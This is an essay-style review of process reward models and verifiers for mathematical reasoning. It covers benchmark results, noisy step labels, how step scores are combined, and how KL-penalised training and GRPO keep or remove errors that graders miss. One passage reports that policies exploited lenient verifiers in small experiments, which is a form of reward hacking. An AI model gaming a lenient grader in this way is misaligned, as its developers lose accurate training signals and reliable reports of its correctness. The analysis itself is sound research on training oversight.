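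ProcessBench also shows how often solutions with flawed reasoning would pass a check of the final answer. Among solutions with the right final answer, the annotators found an error in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models from 2024, so current rates are probably different. The errors aren't all minor, since ProcessBench counts invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications as well as miscalculations. The annotators did not record which kind they found.

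Scores on ProcessBench no longer rise as models improve in general. The benchmark's summary score is the harmonic mean of the two rates in the table, so it is low if either rate is low. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested four recent commercial models. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 85, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80. The much older o1-mini had scored 88 under Zheng and colleagues' prompt. Newer models are far better at mathematics, so it would be surprising if they had become worse at spotting mistakes. The prompts differed, and strong models may also disagree with the labels about when a missing justification counts as an error.

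On PRMBench, the same four models located the first error in only 47% to 49% of cases, while Qwen3-4B, a small open model, did so in 42.5% without extra training. These figures can't be compared with the human score of 83.8, which uses a different measure. About a quarter of PRMBench's cases contain redundant or circular steps, and a grader looking for false mathematics might reasonably pass many of them. The benchmark's labels are probably part of the reason the four strong models scored within two points of each other.

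Mechanical checking can also mislabel steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label steps with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. In a blind audit of the two largest classes of mathematical error in their data, another model judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in each class. They attribute most of these disagreements to steps where the mathematics was correct but the formal version failed.

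Progress among dedicated process reward models seems slower. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a comparison on ProcessBench in which Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from early 2025, still had the best overall result, although the paper's own method beat it on the MATH problems.

### Lenient and strict verifiers

A verifier can fail by accepting a wrong step or by rejecting a correct one. Zhou and colleagues found that both failures partly reflect the verifier's strictness rather than its mathematical ability.

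In one example, a chain of thought about a bandage problem makes a minor error, simplifying (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. Qwen3-8B accepted the step, and its written check restated the chain's reasoning without redoing the calculation. In other cases, the model rejected correct steps over wording, such as which side of a rectangle counts as its length.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the verifier was biased towards a verdict before it wrote the check. They recorded its internal activations just before it correctly rejected wrong steps and just before it wrongly accepted them. Then they added the average difference between the two to its activations at each paragraph break while it checked new solutions. This push towards strictness led the same model to work out the bandage sum and find the error. At the best setting, it reduced missed errors on the MATH problems by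 a third. A push in the other direction reduced wrongful rejections by 57%.

Applying either push to every solution made the opposite failure more common. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a small classifier that estimates whether a solution is correct and then chooses which push to apply. On top of a prompt for a more critical check, this raised Qwen3-8B's overall ProcessBench score from 69.9 to 72.3. The improvement is modest, and their tests on the Hard2Verify benchmark confirmed that errors in harder work remained difficult to find.

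A verifier can miss an error that it has the ability to catch. Its detection rate is also uninformative without the rate at which it wrongly rejects correct chains. A verifier that rejects everything catches every error, but its score gap is zero because it gives correct and flawed chains the same low score. For training, leniency may be more dangerous than strictness. In small experiments with checkable rules, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that policies exploited lenient verifiers, while overly strict ones only weakened the training signal.

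### How far Premise 1 holds

Premise 1 is nearly true of some older open process reward models, such as the RLHFlow model and ReasonEval-7B, and of very small language models used as verifiers. It is false for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM when a chain's numbers contradict the question throughout. Skywork's response to the same fault is weaker but still substantial. For strong language models that write out a check, the premise is probably false on school mathematics, where o1-mini located nearly 90% of errors two years ago. The evidence on olympiad problems is mixed, and poor labels make it hard to say how many errors the best models miss.

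None of these studies measured the score gap separately for single wrong operands, wrong operators and arithmetic slips, or compared it with the score changes that harmless rewording causes in the same chains. The most useful test would combine the two designs by collecting real slips from a current model and repairing each one, which would give matched pairs with natural errors. Scoring several rewordings of each repaired chain would then show whether the gap exceeds the reward model's own noise. The test would also have to include the reward models that leading developers use in their own training, because the published results cover only open reward models and general-purpose models prompted to act as graders.

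## Why a learned score barely moves when one step is wrong

Some graders find most errors and others miss most of them, so near-ties are not inherent in learned scores. They probably come from how developers build particular reward models. The labels matter most, because a reward model that fits its training data perfectly also reproduces any ties in that data.

### Preferences from people who miss the slip

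The usual loss for training on pairs of chains comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a labeller prefers the correct chain with probability σ(Δ). If labellers pick the flawed chain in a fraction q of pairs, the average loss is

L(Δ) = −(1 − q) · log σ(Δ) − q · log σ(−Δ)

This is smallest where σ(Δ) = 1 − q, so the best-fitting gap is

Δ* = ln( (1 − q) / q )

Suppose labellers often overlook the wrong price in the wrong-operand chain and pick that chain 40% of the time. The best-fitting score gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If they pick a chain with a gross error only 2% of the time, the gap is ln(49) = 3.9, almost ten times as large. The gap reflects how often labellers noticed an error, regardless of its importance.

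The effect of a 0.41 gap in reward depends on how training uses the scores. With a KL penalty of weight 0.04, and nothing else affecting the scores, the gap would multiply the odds in favour of the correct chain by about 25,000. But in a GRPO group where gross errors and differences in wording give the scores a standard deviation of 3, the same gap is only 0.14 standard deviations.

People find these errors hard to see, which makes a rate of 40% plausible. Uesato and colleagues had pairs of annotators judge solutions with right final answers, and the pairs agreed on whether the working was correct 87% of the time. Most of that agreement came from both accepting the solution. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. If both annotators flagged equally many solutions, these figures imply that when one flagged a solution, the other did so only about 41% of the time.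 Some disagreements were false alarms, including one over a blank line. On the training data, which included many wrong answers, annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time.

Developers can avoid this noise by sorting chains with an answer check, at least when the slip changes the answer. The choice of training pairs is still a problem. For each bad chain in mathematics, Feng and colleagues had the model argue for a random number between 0 and 100. On the pens problem, that number would be 48, the result of the wrong-operand chain, only about once in a hundred draws. A chain that reaches 83 has to contain a much more obvious error.

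If the training pairs contain only gross errors, the loss doesn't determine the gap between near-identical chains. One reward model might recompute every product, while another only checks whether the chain multiplies quantities by prices and adds the results. Both could score the correct chain 3.9 points above the one that argues for 83, and their losses would be equal, but only the first would mark down a chain for 12 × 3 = 34. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between the two models, so which one training produces depends on what the network learned beforehand and which pattern is easier to learn.

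### Outcome labels

Outcome labels count a chain as correct when its errors cancel out, so a reward model that fits those labels perfectly scores it the same as a chain with no errors. Uesato and colleagues publish a real example, in which a boat takes on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet rowed. The chain divides 2 by 10 but gives the result, 0.2 litres, as the amount for every 10 feet instead of for each foot. The final answer, 16 litres, is still right, so an outcome label would count the whole chain as correct.

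Most slips change the answer, so a reward model trained on outcome labels learns to score them low. If only 10% of the chains that contain 12 × 3 = 34 reach the correct answer, 56, an ideal outcome reward model gives a score of 0.10 just after that line. Outcome labels are misleading mainly on problem sets where errors often leave the answer unchanged. On data like ProcessBench's Omni-MATH solutions, about half of the chains labelled "correct" would be flawed.

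A reward model trained on outcome labels can still learn to assess individual steps. Uesato and colleagues trained one on GSM8K, and its predictions after each step agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with outcome labels, the kind it was trained to predict.

Part of this difference is expected, because when a chain starts well and fails later, its correct early steps carry the outcome label "incorrect", and no model could predict every later failure. But the reward model was probably checking steps, because the same pattern appeared on the last step, where the two kinds of label differ only if the answer is right and the working is wrong. Using this model instead of a majority vote to choose among sampled solutions also cut the share of right-answer solutions that had a wrong step from 11.4% to 4.4%.

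Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the network than working out the final answer internally. They caution that this may depend on the domain, because wrong steps in school mathematics rarely lead to right answers.

A more recent experiment suggests that the benefit is much greater when the reward model writes out its check. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models write out a check of each chain, label each step, and then judge the whole chain. The reward was 1 if the final judgement matched the outcome label and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. After training on about 3,200 chains, one 4-billion-parameter model's overall ProcessBench score rose from 63.8 to 77.7. The score of a version of the model built for longer reasoning rose from 60.3 to 85.2.

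The same paper reports results for the first of these models when trained with two methods that derive step scores from outcome labels without a written check. These methods scored only 28.6 and 26.7 on the same number of chains, and 45.3 and 41.5 on 197,000. The labels and the underlying model were the same, so much of the weakness came from how these methods turned outcomes into step scores.

Fan and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how much a written check must reveal about the steps. In bits of information, and leaving aside anything the model can infer before it starts writing, the limit is

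I(check; step labels) ≥ H(outcome) − H(verdict error) − H(outcome | step labels)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. The second is the uncertainty implied by the verifier's error rate, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step label is known. Suppose half of the chains have correct answers and the verifier's verdict is wrong 10% of the time. If every error makes the answer wrong, the limit is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits, so the check must contain information about the steps. If two thirds of the chains contain an error and a quarter of those still reach the correct answer, the third term rises to 0.54 and the limit falls just below zero. The limit then guarantees nothing, although a verifier may still check steps well. On Omni-MATH, where chains with errors and correct answers are common, Fan and colleagues'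 best model still scored 80.0.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them by sampling K continuations from each step and checking their final answers. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, describe the two common rules:

soft label = (number of successful continuations) / K

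hard label = 1 if at least one continuation succeeds, otherwise 0

Suppose a chain contains 12 × 3 = 34 and 5 of 8 continuations correct the error. The wrong step then gets a soft label of 0.625, with a standard error of √(0.625 × 0.375 / 8), or about 0.17, so another 8 samples could easily give 0.5 or 0.75. Under the hard rule, the label is 1, the same as for a correct step.

The hard rule makes false positives likely even when repairs are uncommon. If each continuation has a 10% chance of repairing the error, at least one of eight will repair it 57% of the time. If the chance is 30%, this rises to 94%. On difficult problems, the rule can also mislabel correct steps. If the policy succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct step, that step will get the label 0 about two-thirds of the time.

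Stricter rules don't solve this. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried requiring more successes out of eight attempts in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the paper that introduced Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Their reward models became worse both at finding errors and at choosing among solutions. A likely reason is that stricter rules reject more correct steps on hard problems. The underlying problem is that a success rate measures how likely the policy is to reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct.

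Zhang and colleagues also compared three sources of labels for training 7-billion-parameter reward models. Two of the models used the same 860,000 chains:

| Source of step labels | Chains | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter language model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

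Sampling worked best on grade-school problems and worst on olympiad problems. This fits the mechanism, since a policy's chance of solving the problem from a given step should be a less reliable sign of whether that step is correct when the problem is hard.

Xie and colleagues measured the noise by comparing hard labels with human ones. With K set to 8, the labels were right only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Using a stronger model didn't help. Labels from a general 32-billion-parameter Qwen model were 63% accurate, compared with 67% for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical model. A stronger model fails less often after correct steps, but it also repairs more wrong ones.

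One of their examples shows how this noise affects a trained score. A chain meant to find the prime factors of 10101 treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. A reward model trained on the noisy labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, barely less than the 90.1 it gave the previous, correct step. It also made the opposite mistake in another chain, giving only 40.3 to a correct conversion of a number from base 3.

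Xie and colleagues reduced the noise in two stages. They first had a language model read each successful continuation and discount it as evidence for any step it explicitly corrected. They then trained a reward model on the new labels, replaced any label that differed sharply from the model's prediction, and trained again, repeating this several times. The average ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. The score for the false claim about 481 fell from 88.9 to 42.6 and then to 35.8.

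These results are good evidence that labels cause much of the problem, because the network and the original chains stayed the same. However, Xie and colleagues tested reward models with at most 7 billion parameters and did not use them to fine-tune a policy.

Other work agrees about the noise. *SCAN* (2025) treats a high noise ratio as one of two main problems with sampled labels. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies reasoning about images as well as text, found that steps labelled correct on the strength of very few successes act like wrong steps with flipped labels. It also derives how random flips affect training. If q is the true probability that a step is correct and η is the fraction of labels flipped, the average squared size of an update, even for a model that already predicts q perfectly, is proportional to

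(1 − 4η) · q(1 − q) + η

For a step that is almost certainly wrong (q = 0.02), flipping 10% of the labels raises this from 0.020 to 0.112. The updates become much larger on average, but nearly all of the increase is noise.

Labels that count a mistake as correct if it is later fixed produce false positives. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) considers these worse than false negatives because they can steer a policy onto a wrong path.

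### How step scores are combined

A process reward model can give a wrong step a clearly lower score while the chain's overall score hardly changes. Suppose it gives the five steps of a sound chain 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95. In a flawed copy, the third step gets 0.80 and the other scores stay the same.

| Rule for the whole chain | Sound chain | Flawed chain | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
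| Mean | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Product | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.15 |

The mean becomes less sensitive as chains get longer. With 20 steps, the same drop of 0.17 would lower the mean by less than 0.01. The product has a different weakness, since every additional step lowers it a little. If sound steps score 0.97 each, a 20-step chain with one step at 0.80 gets 0.45, while a sound 27-step chain gets 0.44.

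The minimum doesn't have either problem, but it reflects a wrong step only if that step has the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues found that for four open process reward models, including Math-Shepherd-7B and a Skywork model, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If the final step in the example scored 0.78 in both chains, both would have the same minimum, despite the drop to 0.80 in the middle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models have shifted towards judging outcomes, partly because developers tuned them to select right answers.

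The last score misses an error only if the scores rise again after it. A process reward model can score whether all the steps so far are correct, so one error should keep every later score low. In the 481 example, Xie and colleagues' final model gave the remaining steps scores between 27 and 41, so the last score would still have shown the mistake.

The best way to combine step scores into one score for a chain depends on what the step scores mean. For reward models trained on sampled continuations, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score selected right answers better than the minimum or product did. Each score already estimates the chance of a right final answer, so multiplying the scores counts that chance repeatedly. For models trained on human labels or a language model's judgements, the minimum and product worked better than the last score.

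How a developer combines scores also affects what the model learns. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained step scores using only a label for the whole chain. If training averages the step scores, every step receives the same share of the credit or blame, including correct steps in a flawed chain. When they instead used the highest error probability, which seems more logical because one error is enough to spoil a chain, the model soon gave every early step an error probability near zero and reacted only at the end. The last step comes after all the others, so the model could predict the label from it alone.

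One compromise is a weighted average that gives suspicious steps more weight. If pₜ is the estimated probability of an error by step t, the step's weight is proportional to exp(pₜ/α), so a smaller α puts more weight on the step with the highest probability. If we treat one minus each score in the flawed chain as an error probability and set α to 0.2, the third step gets 36% of the weight, compared with 20% in a plain average.

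With final answers as labels, this method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, slightly ahead of the best alternative that Jia and colleagues trained on the same model. In a separate test, they used human annotations to label each chain by whether it contained any error, and the method scored 64.3, close to a model trained on the individual step labels. The two experiments used different underlying models, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the second shows that a model can learn to find errors from one label per chain, as long as the label reflects errors in the working and not just in the answer.

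### Limited capacity and a changing policy

A reward model that outputs only a score must do all its checking in the computation that produces the score. A small network may be unable to verify every product in a long chain, and because the labels are noisy, learning to do so would barely improve the loss. If the model gives both responses in a pair the same score, the average Bradley–Terry loss is ln 2, or 0.693. The best-fitting score gap lowers this to 0.673 for slips that labellers get wrong 40% of the time, and to 0.098 for gross errors that they get wrong 2% of the time. If 5% of the training pairs contain slips and the rest contain gross errors, learning to detect slips reduces the total loss by 0.001, compared with 0.565 for gross errors, so a network with limited capacity will fit the gross errors first.

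A larger network could learn both patterns, but with the same labels it would still learn a score gap of 0.41 for slips. With accurate labels, detecting slips would reduce the loss about 35 times as much, even for the small network.

The policy changes during fine-tuning, while the reward model often stays fixed. Suppose that out of 1,000 chains, 90 contain gross errors and 10 contain slips. The reward model ranks a chain with a gross error below a correct chain 98% of the time, but a chain with a slip only 60% of the time. Overall, it ranks about 94% of the flawed chains correctly. If training removes nine tenths of the gross errors and none of the slips, that figure falls to about 78%, because most of the remaining flawed chains contain slips, which the reward model often misses.

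New policies can also write chains unlike those in the reward model's training set. Liu and colleagues conclude from their survey that reward models, especially those that output only a number, often do worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. Continuation labels also depend on the policy that wrote the continuations. A wrong step labeled 0.625 might get 0.875 from a later policy that is better at correcting mistakes. Retraining the reward model on recent chains should help, though the benefit may be small when the policy changes little. In early experiments that started from a policy trained on human-written solutions, Uesato and colleagues found that retraining made no significant difference.

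A larger reward model might check arithmetic more reliably and score unfamiliar chains more accurately. But size alone can't correct a label that counts a flawed chain as sound, or undo the averaging that dilutes a drop in one step's score.

Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the two effects. They tested reward models on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have right answers but wrong steps. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels located the error in about 4% of them. The same starting model reached 33% when trained on human labels. It reached 56% when trained on a larger set that left out chains where continuation labels disagreed with a language model's judgements. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on labels made in this last way reached 66%. The training sets also differed in size and in the chains they contained, so labels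 don't account for the whole improvement at 7 billion parameters.

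## Why fine-tuning keeps errors the score does not punish

According to Premise 2, training removes only faults that lower the score. Whether it removes a particular fault depends on the training method as well as on how much the fault lowers the score. The effect is easiest to calculate exactly when training uses a KL penalty.

### Ties under a KL penalty

For a single problem, the training objective with a KL penalty is a sum over chains y. Training looks for the probabilities π(y), adding up to 1, that maximise

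Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the answer. Add a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β · [ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

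A chain's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The rescaling cancels when we divide one chain's probability by another's, so, as before, a score gap of Δ multiplies the odds in favour of the correct chain by exp(Δ/β). If the scores tie, this factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose a policy initially writes correct chains 30% of the time, chains with a minor error 50% of the time and chains with a gross error 20% of the time. The reward model gives 1 to both correct chains and chains with a minor error, and 0 to chains with a gross error. If β is 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies a chain's weight by exp(1/β) = exp(10), about 22,000, while a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. After rescaling, chains with gross errors have almost disappeared, 37.5% of chains are correct and 62.5% have a minor error.

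Chains with minor errors still outnumber correct chains 5 to 3. But minor errors are now more common than before training, because training moved probability from gross errors to the other two groups in proportion to their size. The policy has improved by most measures, since it is right more often and its average reward has risen from 0.8 to almost 1.

The table repeats the calculation for other score gaps and values of β. It shows the final share of chains with a minor error, which started at 50%.

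| β | No gap | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 58% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 62.5% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.04 | 62.5% | 32% | under 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 62.5% | 1% | almost 0 |

A gap of 0.05 only keeps minor errors at their starting level when β is 0.1, but nearly eliminates them when β is 0.01. Researchers use weights across this range. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), for example, tried values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small Qwen model. However, strong penalties can reduce how many problems the policy solves. On one of the paper's tasks, the policy trained with β at 0.3 solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for a method that rehearses earlier correct solutions instead.

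A weaker penalty helps only if the correct chain scores higher than the flawed one. Suppose it scores 0.05 higher on half the problems and 0.05 lower on the rest. If β is 0.01 and each problem is treated separately, the policy produces chains with minor errors 1% of the time on the first half and 99.6% of the time on the second.

When two chains tie, any other part of the reward decides between them. *The Policy Cliff* discusses such tie-breakers as a tool, since a small penalty for wordiness or a bonus for correct formatting can steer a policy among equally scored options. But a tie-breaker can also favour a mistake by accident. A chain that omits a term is often shorter than the correct one, so a length penalty might give it a reward 0.01 higher. That difference multiplies the odds of the flawed chain by about 1.1 when β is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.001.

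### Ties without a penalty

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes a policy to concentrate on a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this push. Without the penalty, training may therefore favour one response over another even when both earn the same reward.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this case with a softmax policy. Each possible output has a number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to exp(logit). In the simplest version, where outputs have nothing in common, training changes the logit of chain y at the rate

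π(y) · ( r(y) − V )

where V is the policy's current average reward. The difference r(y) − V is the chain's advantage before any rescaling. The factor π(y) means that a chain has more influence on training the more often the policy writes it.

In the example above, V starts at 0.8. The logit for correct chains therefore rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the logit for chains with a minor error rises at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, although both have the same reward. The more common chain gains faster, which makes it more common still. Solving the equations for this example gives:

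| Gross errors | Correct chains | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 31% | 59% |
| 1% | 21% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 90% |

By the last row, correct chains have lost two thirds of their share, even though no flawed chain ever scored above a correct one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar pattern for GRPO. It groups chains into recurring ways of solving a problem and shows that, if the verifier is better than chance, the correct way that was most likely at the start eventually takes all the probability. The incorrect ways become more equally likely as their total share shrinks. But the update depends on chains' correctness only through their rewards, so a flawed way that always scores as well as the correct ones should gain or lose probability as if it were correct.

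The same mechanism removes errors that start out rare. In the pens problem, the policy writes the correct chain 70% of the time, the wrong-operand chain 10% of the time, and gross errors the other 20%. If the reward model scores the first two equally, the wrong-operand chain falls to about 3% by the time gross errors have fallen to 1%. Under a KL penalty, it would have risen to 12.5%. So a tie mainly entrenches errors that a policy already makes more often than not. This is a problem for weak policies on hard problems, but it weakens Premise 3 for strong policies that slip occasionally.

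Whether a flawed chain is more common than a correct solution depends on how chains are grouped. A correct solution may come in twenty wordings, each rarer than a particular flawed chain. In a real network, reinforcing one wording usually makes the others more likely too, so the group probably matters more than the single chain. But nobody can tell from the text which chains belong together.

A small gap in score does not reverse the effect immediately. If chains with a minor error score 0.95, the average reward V starts at 0.775, and the logit for correct chains rises at 0.0675 while the one for minor errors rises at 0.0875. Correct chains would gain faster from the start only if minor errors scored below 0.90. At a score of 0.95, the logit for minor errors starts to fall only once V passes 0.95, which happens when gross errors are less than about a nineteenth as common as correct chains.

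### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort reward errors, meaning any difference between the score an output gets and the score it deserves. They sort them by the effect on the true reward during training:

- An error is harmful if a bad output scores higher than the best one, since the policy may then learn to produce it. It is also harmful if a bad output scores above the policy's average but below the best output, and the policy writes it more often than the best one. The policy can then stall around the bad output for a long time.
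- An error is usually benign if the wrong score is still below the policy's starting average, because training will push the output down anyway. Errors on outputs that the policy hardly ever writes are benign as well.
- An error is beneficial if it gives too low a score to a mediocre output that is more common than the best one, because this prevents the stall.

The delay caused by a mediocre output has no upper limit. If p is the starting probability of the best output, the time needed to reach nearly the best reward grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) when the mediocre output gets its correct score, but no faster than 1/p when it gets the lowest score. The ratio of these bounds gives the minimum slowdown. Leaving constants aside, it increases only about threefold when the best output becomes a million times rarer, but the actual slowdown may be greater.

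A minor error can fall into any of these classes. If a chain with a wrong answer deserves a reward of 0, scoring it 0.6 is harmful when the policy's average reward is 0.4 but probably harmless when the average is 0.8. The same reward model could therefore preserve small errors in a weak policy and help remove them from a stronger one.

The theory can also be used to assess partial credit for chains with minor errors, such as the half marks in DeepSeekMath-V2. Suppose a policy writes correct proofs 5% of the time, proofs with a minor error 50% of the time, and worthless proofs otherwise. With half marks, the average reward is 0.30, so the logit for minor errors rises at a rate of 0.10 and the logit for correct proofs at only 0.035. If minor errors get no credit, their logit falls and the logit for correct proofs rises at 0.0475. In the earlier example, where 30% of chains were already correct,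 half marks would be below the average reward of 0.55, so training would lower the logit for minor errors from the start.

To test this, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave partial credit, 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other was all-or-nothing, giving 1 only if the response followed both. When one instruction was initially much easier for the policy, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. Exceptions included cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. A policy that never produces a fully correct output can't learn anything from the all-or-nothing reward.

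The proofs use a simplified setting in which the policy is a linear softmax model, there is only one problem, and training uses exact averages instead of the samples a real run relies on. The main theorem also assumes that the outputs are unrelated, but a correct chain and a copy of it with one wrong digit are closely related.

Shang and colleagues represent similarity by giving each output a list of features, whose overlap determines how much training on one output moves the other. If the correct and flawed chains have feature vectors of length 1 that overlap by ρ, and neither overlaps with the gross errors, their logits move apart at 1 − ρ times the rate for unrelated chains, or a tenth of that rate when ρ is 0.9. Because training moves similar chains together, a common slip takes over more slowly when the scores tie and is also removed more slowly when they differ.

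Low scores can, however, do harm when outputs are very similar. Shang and colleagues prove, for one particular arrangement of features, that giving a mediocre output a very low score can stop the policy from ever reaching the best one, because the punishment also makes the best output less likely. In that setting, a middling score helps even if the output deserves a low one. This is a reason for caution about punishing a single slip as severely as a worthless chain, though it is unclear how closely real chains match that arrangement.

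The classification is somewhat useful for predicting training results. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual measure of ranking accuracy to ignore mistakes that are harmless according to their theory. The adjusted measure was usually better at predicting which of 13 reward models would improve a language model most, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### Small gaps in GRPO

Under GRPO, the effect of a small score gap between two chains depends on the other scores in the group. Suppose four chains score 0.92 (correct), 0.90 (minor error), 0.10 and 0.10 (gross errors). The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.405, so the advantages are +1.02, +0.98, −1.00 and −1.00. Training reinforces the flawed chain almost as strongly as the correct one.

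If half of a group scores 0.92 and the other half 0.90, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for the pair scored 0.90 and 0.89. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, so an exact tie still gives no training signal.

GRPO should therefore treat minor errors differently as training goes on. When gross errors make up 20% of chains, a group of eight has a 17% chance of containing none. When they make up 2%, the chance is 85%. Early on, a chain with a minor error is rewarded in most groups because it is better than a chain with a gross error. Later, most groups compare it only with chains that are correct or nearly so. Larger groups delay the change. With 64 chains per group, as in the DeepSeekMath run, the chance of having no gross errors is less than one in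 a million when they make up 20% of chains, and only 27% when they make up 2%.

An important objection to Premise 2 is that GRPO can eventually give even a 0.02 gap in score as much weight as a large one, if the gap reliably favours the correct chain.

Other algorithms are less sensitive to small gaps. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the main difference between these three popular methods to how they handle the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, so the advantages in the group of 0.92s and 0.90s are only +0.01 and −0.01, about a fortieth of those in the mixed group. DAPO leaves out groups in which all the rewards are equal, but keeps those in which they are nearly equal.

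The rescaling that helps when a gap is reliable also magnifies noise. Three correct solutions that score 0.93, 0.90 and 0.84 because of their wording get advantages of about +1.07, +0.27 and −1.34. Although none of them contains an error, the update is as strong as one that separates right from wrong. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together. In its experiments with a learned reward model, leaving out the division improved the quality of responses. *RAGEN-2* (2026) similarly derives a lower bound on the error of each update, which rises as the variance of rewards within a group shrinks.

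*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains models to make recommendations, gives an extreme case. Its reward is the share of up to 40 people who named an item. If only one list in a group matches anyone's choice, it gets the same advantage whether it matches one person or all 40. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. A version on another model that also controlled list length trained normally, so such failures are possible but not typical.

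For a pair of chains, the more reliably the correct one scores higher, the stronger the training signal. If it scores higher 54% of the time, its average advantage in a group of two is 0.54 − 0.46 = +0.08, compared with +1 if it always scored higher. If the scoring errors are random, training still moves in the right direction, but slowly.

### The index J

Rad and colleagues work out a similar rule for rewards that are either 0 or 1. The false positive rate is the share of bad chains that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of good chains that it rejects. They combine the two in an index from statistics, Youden's J:

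J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

This equals the acceptance rate for good chains minus the acceptance rate for bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts good and bad chains equally often, and negative for one that accepts bad chains more often.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, explain why J matters. If a verifier has a false positive rate of a and a false negative rate of b, a bad chain has an average reward of a and a good chain has an average reward of 1 − b. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only the difference, 1 − b − a, can affect learning. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, the share of bad chains p changes at a rate of

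−η · (J / σ) · p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, bad chains eventually disappear, and a lower J mainly makes this slower. If J is 0, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, bad chains take over. A KL penalty changes the end point. When J is positive, the share of bad chains settles somewhere below its starting value, and when J is 0, it stays at that value.

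Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code while flipping verdicts at random. The model initially solved 12.8% of the test problems. After 1,410 steps without a KL penalty, it solved 20.8% when trained on correct verdicts, 18.6% with J at 0.7, 13.4% with J at 0 and 0.2% with J at −0.1. With J at 0.3, it solved 16.0% when all the wrong verdicts were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives. The runs were too short to show whether training on noisy verdicts would eventually catch up with training on correct ones.

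Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct chains and 90% of chains with a minor error. Its false positive rate is 0.9 and its false negative rate is 0.1, so J is 0. If it accepts 85% of the flawed chains instead, J is 0.05. By Rad and colleagues' rule, halving J roughly doubles the number of training steps needed, so this verifier would need about 20 times as many steps as a perfect one, whose J is 1.

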